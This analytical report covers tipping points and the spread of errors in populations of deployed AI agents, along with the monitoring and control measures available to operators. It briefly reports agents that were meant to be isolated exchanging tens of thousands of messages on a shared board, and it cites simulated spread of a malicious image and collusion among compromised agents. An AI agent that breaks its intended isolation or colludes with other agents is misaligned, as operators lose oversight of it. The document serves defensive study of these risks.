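Tools that let agents change things outside themselves can create new links, even between agents that never exchange messages, for example when one edits a document that the other reads. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a study of 177,436 MCP tools in which the share able to make such changes rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Agents can also create links that nobody planned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from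 Redwood Research, describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated but that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board.

Most company systems seem more rigid than this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had deployed or were piloting agents, 16 of which had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. In the accompanying survey, 92.5% of systems mainly served people rather than other software. The data date from April to November 2025, so they may understate how much agents interact now.

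A model update can also cause a shift without changing any links between agents. The tipping point depends on how agents respond to their contacts, so a new model version can move it. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows. If thousands of agents use the same model, they may all change on the same day.

### Do deployed agents respond to one another?

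Laboratory experiments leave little doubt that language-model agents can influence one another. In a small experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions the model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers, with no sudden drop. Each version depended only on the one before, so the experiment had no feedback.

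Their main example of feedback between deployed systems is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading volume was almost eight times that of the previous day. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs made the crash worse but did not cause it. The case shows how quickly automated systems can reinforce one another. But those programs were much simpler than today's agents and, unlike most agent teams, they all responded to the same prices.

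Fixed message budgets and human checks could keep such feedback weak in real deployments. If agents have such budgets, extra links do not raise the error reproduction factor. People also check the agents' work in many systems, and Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

The effect of human approval depends on where it happens. If a reviewer reads every message between agents and stops a share of the errors, the reproduction factor falls by the same share. For the ring of 100 agents with a coordinator, where the factor was 2.2, the reviewer would have to stop more than 55% of errors to bring it below 1. If people approve only the final result, errors can still spread among the agents before anyone looks. Approving every message is also impractical on a large scale. Jin and colleagues recorded four or five payments per second.

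Hammond and colleagues expect competition to favour agents that act without human oversight, but recent survey data point the other way. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of organisations with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect different respondents, and 56% is still a majority.

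### What locating a tipping point would take

To say that a population is near a tipping point, researchers need to know both its current state and the value at which it would shift. The measurements they need depend on the kind of shift.

| Possible shift | What to measure | Closest evidence outside simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups merge | Which agents can reach which others | Maps of the Pilot Protocol and Moltbook |
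| An error spreads widely | Links, adoption rate and time to correction | The same maps, which cover only links |
| Agents copy enough of their contacts | Response at each number of contacts, and share already active | Tests of single models |
| A minority overturns a convention | Critical mass in each direction, and the minority's share of conversations | Experiments with people |
| Failures spread to dependent agents | Spare capacity, and share of agents that depend on each other | Effects of outages at model providers |

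The Pilot Protocol network has eight onward links per agent, so an error could spread widely if it had more than about a 12% chance of crossing each link. Allowing for links that lead back to shared contacts, the figure is closer to 20%. The actual chance is unknown, because the messages are encrypted and a trust link shows only that two agents are allowed to communicate. It could be 1% or 50%, so Calin's data cannot show whether the network is above or below the threshold for errors.

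Other evidence comes from simulations. In *Critical Mass*, Jenkins derives thresholds for the spread of compromised agents and for collusion between agents, then checks them on simulated populations. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one malicious image spread through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. The experiment shows how a message designed to spread behaves above the threshold, but ordinary errors may be far below it.

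Studies that measure both the links and the agents' responses in one live population appear to be rare. Operators are better placed than outside researchers to do this because they can plant harmless false claims in their own systems and track how many agents each one reaches. If agents have similar numbers of links and the claims reach an average of two agents, including the first, the reproduction factor is about 0.5. If they reach an average of ten, it is about 0.9. With 100 planted claims, an estimate near 0.5 would typically be off by about 0.05.

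Operators cannot take these numbers from one another, because models differ too much, as the measurements of critical mass showed. These differences undermine any general claim that agent populations are near a tipping point or that they are safe. Mixing models does not necessarily prevent cascades either, because varied thresholds widen Watts's cascade window. Of the 22 deployed systems for which Pan and colleagues have data, 59% used more than one model.

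### Would operators see a shift coming?

Outsiders have little chance of seeing a threshold in a deployed agent population. In Sohail's sample, 63 of the 76 servers required a login before listing their tools, so a security scanner could not check them. Operators can record everything that happens in their own systems, but they usually cannot record links that run through another company's agents.

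*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes signs that might help detect a nearby threshold. Close to many kinds of tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, because the forces that restore its usual state barely outweigh those that push it away. Random fluctuations also grow larger and last longer.

The conformity model from the first section shows how this works. Agents follow the majority with strength β = 1.5, most of them hold opinion B, and their leaning h towards opinion A slowly increases. A small disturbance then shrinks at a rate of

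1 − β(1 − m²)

per round, where m is the share holding A minus the share holding B, and a round contains as many decisions as there are agents. This rate reaches zero at the tipping point, h = 0.138. The table shows how many rounds a disturbance takes to shrink to about a third of its size.

| Leaning h | Share holding A | Recovery time in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 12% | 2.9 |
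| 0.13 | 17% | 5.9 |
| 0.137 | 19% | 15 |

Most of the slowing in recovery happens very close to the tipping point. At h = 0.10, the population is almost three quarters of the way there, but recovery takes only about one round longer than at the start.

The warning can also fail to appear. If one update raised h from 0.10 to 0.15, the population would jump to A without passing through the range where recovery is slow. This is a serious weakness, because Hammond and colleagues are especially concerned about changes of this kind. In a group of only 50 at h = 0.13, chance alone typically moves the share holding A by about 13 percentage points, and a rise of ten points is enough to make the group switch to A. A group that small would probably switch before anyone could measure its recovery time.

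False alarms are also likely, because recovery slows in the same way before a continuous transition. With no leaning, an evenly split group takes ten rounds to recover at β = 0.9, yet no jump follows as β increases. Agents may also recover slowly for unrelated reasons, such as an overloaded server.

Even an accurate warning system would raise mostly false alarms if shifts were rare. Suppose it catches 90% of shifts and gives a false alarm on 1% of other days, and a shift happens on average once every 1,000 days. About 11 of every 12 alarms would then be false. An alarm is therefore a better reason to run more tests than to shut the agents down.

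Operators who can copy their agents, along with the agents' memories and links, can disturb the copy repeatedly and even push it past its tipping point. This gives them an advantage over ecologists, who cannot duplicate a lake. The copy still needs realistic inputs from the outside world, which are harder to reproduce.

### What operators can do, and what it costs

To map which agents influence which others, the most useful record is what each agent reads, including shared files and tool results, because a list of messages sent misses indirect links. The main difficulty is combining records from different systems. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that the median company runs three platforms for coordinating agents. A complete record also contains a lot of confidential information, which the operator has to protect.

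**Operators should test agents with the number of contacts they will have.** The number of tests grows roughly with the square of the largest number of contacts. At 200 queries for each combination, testing a network whose best-connected agent has 50 contacts takes about 255,000 queries per message. Operators have to repeat the tests whenever they change the model. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year.

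Suppose a test with planted claims in a random network gives a reproduction factor of 0.5 at four links per agent. If the factor grows in proportion to the average number of links, it will reach the threshold of 1 at about eight links per agent. The operator can add one link per agent at a time, let the population settle, and repeat the test. This delays the deployment, and it works less well when agents act only after enough of their contacts have, because large cascades can then be so rare that a few dozen tests miss them.

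Checking messages at hubs makes it harder for errors to spread. In the earlier network of 100,000 agents with 1,000 hubs, an error needed only about a 1% chance of crossing each link to spread widely. A filter that stops 90% of the errors sent to hubs raises that threshold to about 9%, and one that stops 99% raises it to about 66%. Only one agent in a hundred needs a filter, but filtering still takes considerable resources because hubs receive about half of all messages.

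Watching hubs may give little advance notice of a new convention. In the naming game with GPT-4o in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, agents with few links took at most about 1.8 times as long as hubs to reach the same rate of successful meetings, and for some word pairs there was almost no difference.

An operator can **limit each agent's exposure** by capping how many messages it reads or sends, or by charging more for messages at busy times, as Hammond and colleagues suggest. Only 36% of the companies in the KPMG survey had direct controls on how much their AI systems process. A cap slows agreement and leaves fewer independent answers to compare. It can also backfire if agents act once a fixed fraction of their contacts have done so, because having fewer contacts can bring a network back into Watts's cascade window.

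**Using different models** reduces the chance that one faulty update affects every agent, but it adds engineering work. Among the companies in Marshall's report that had replaced a model, 70% needed at least a few weeks of additional engineering, and only 13% found the change almost effortless. The benefit may also be smaller than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes. Operators can get some of the benefit with less work by updating agents in batches, so that a bad version reaches only a few of them at first.

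Operators need to be able to cut links between agents quickly. If the number of agents holding an error doubles every minute, it grows from one to over 1,000 in ten minutes. A person who has to read an alert and find the right controls may be too late, so the cut probably has to be automatic. Stock exchanges have similar rules for halting trading, and a temporary halt helped to end the 2010 crash. Not all companies are ready for this. Plumb reports that 21% cannot stop an agent's runaway spending in real time.

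Every false trigger interrupts useful work, and isolating some agents can overload those that take over their tasks. Cutting links may not reverse a shift that has already happened, because the agents may keep the new behaviour in memory. Operators therefore need to save copies of the agents' earlier states and practise restoring them. However, restoring an old copy erases everything the agents have learned since, including any corrections.
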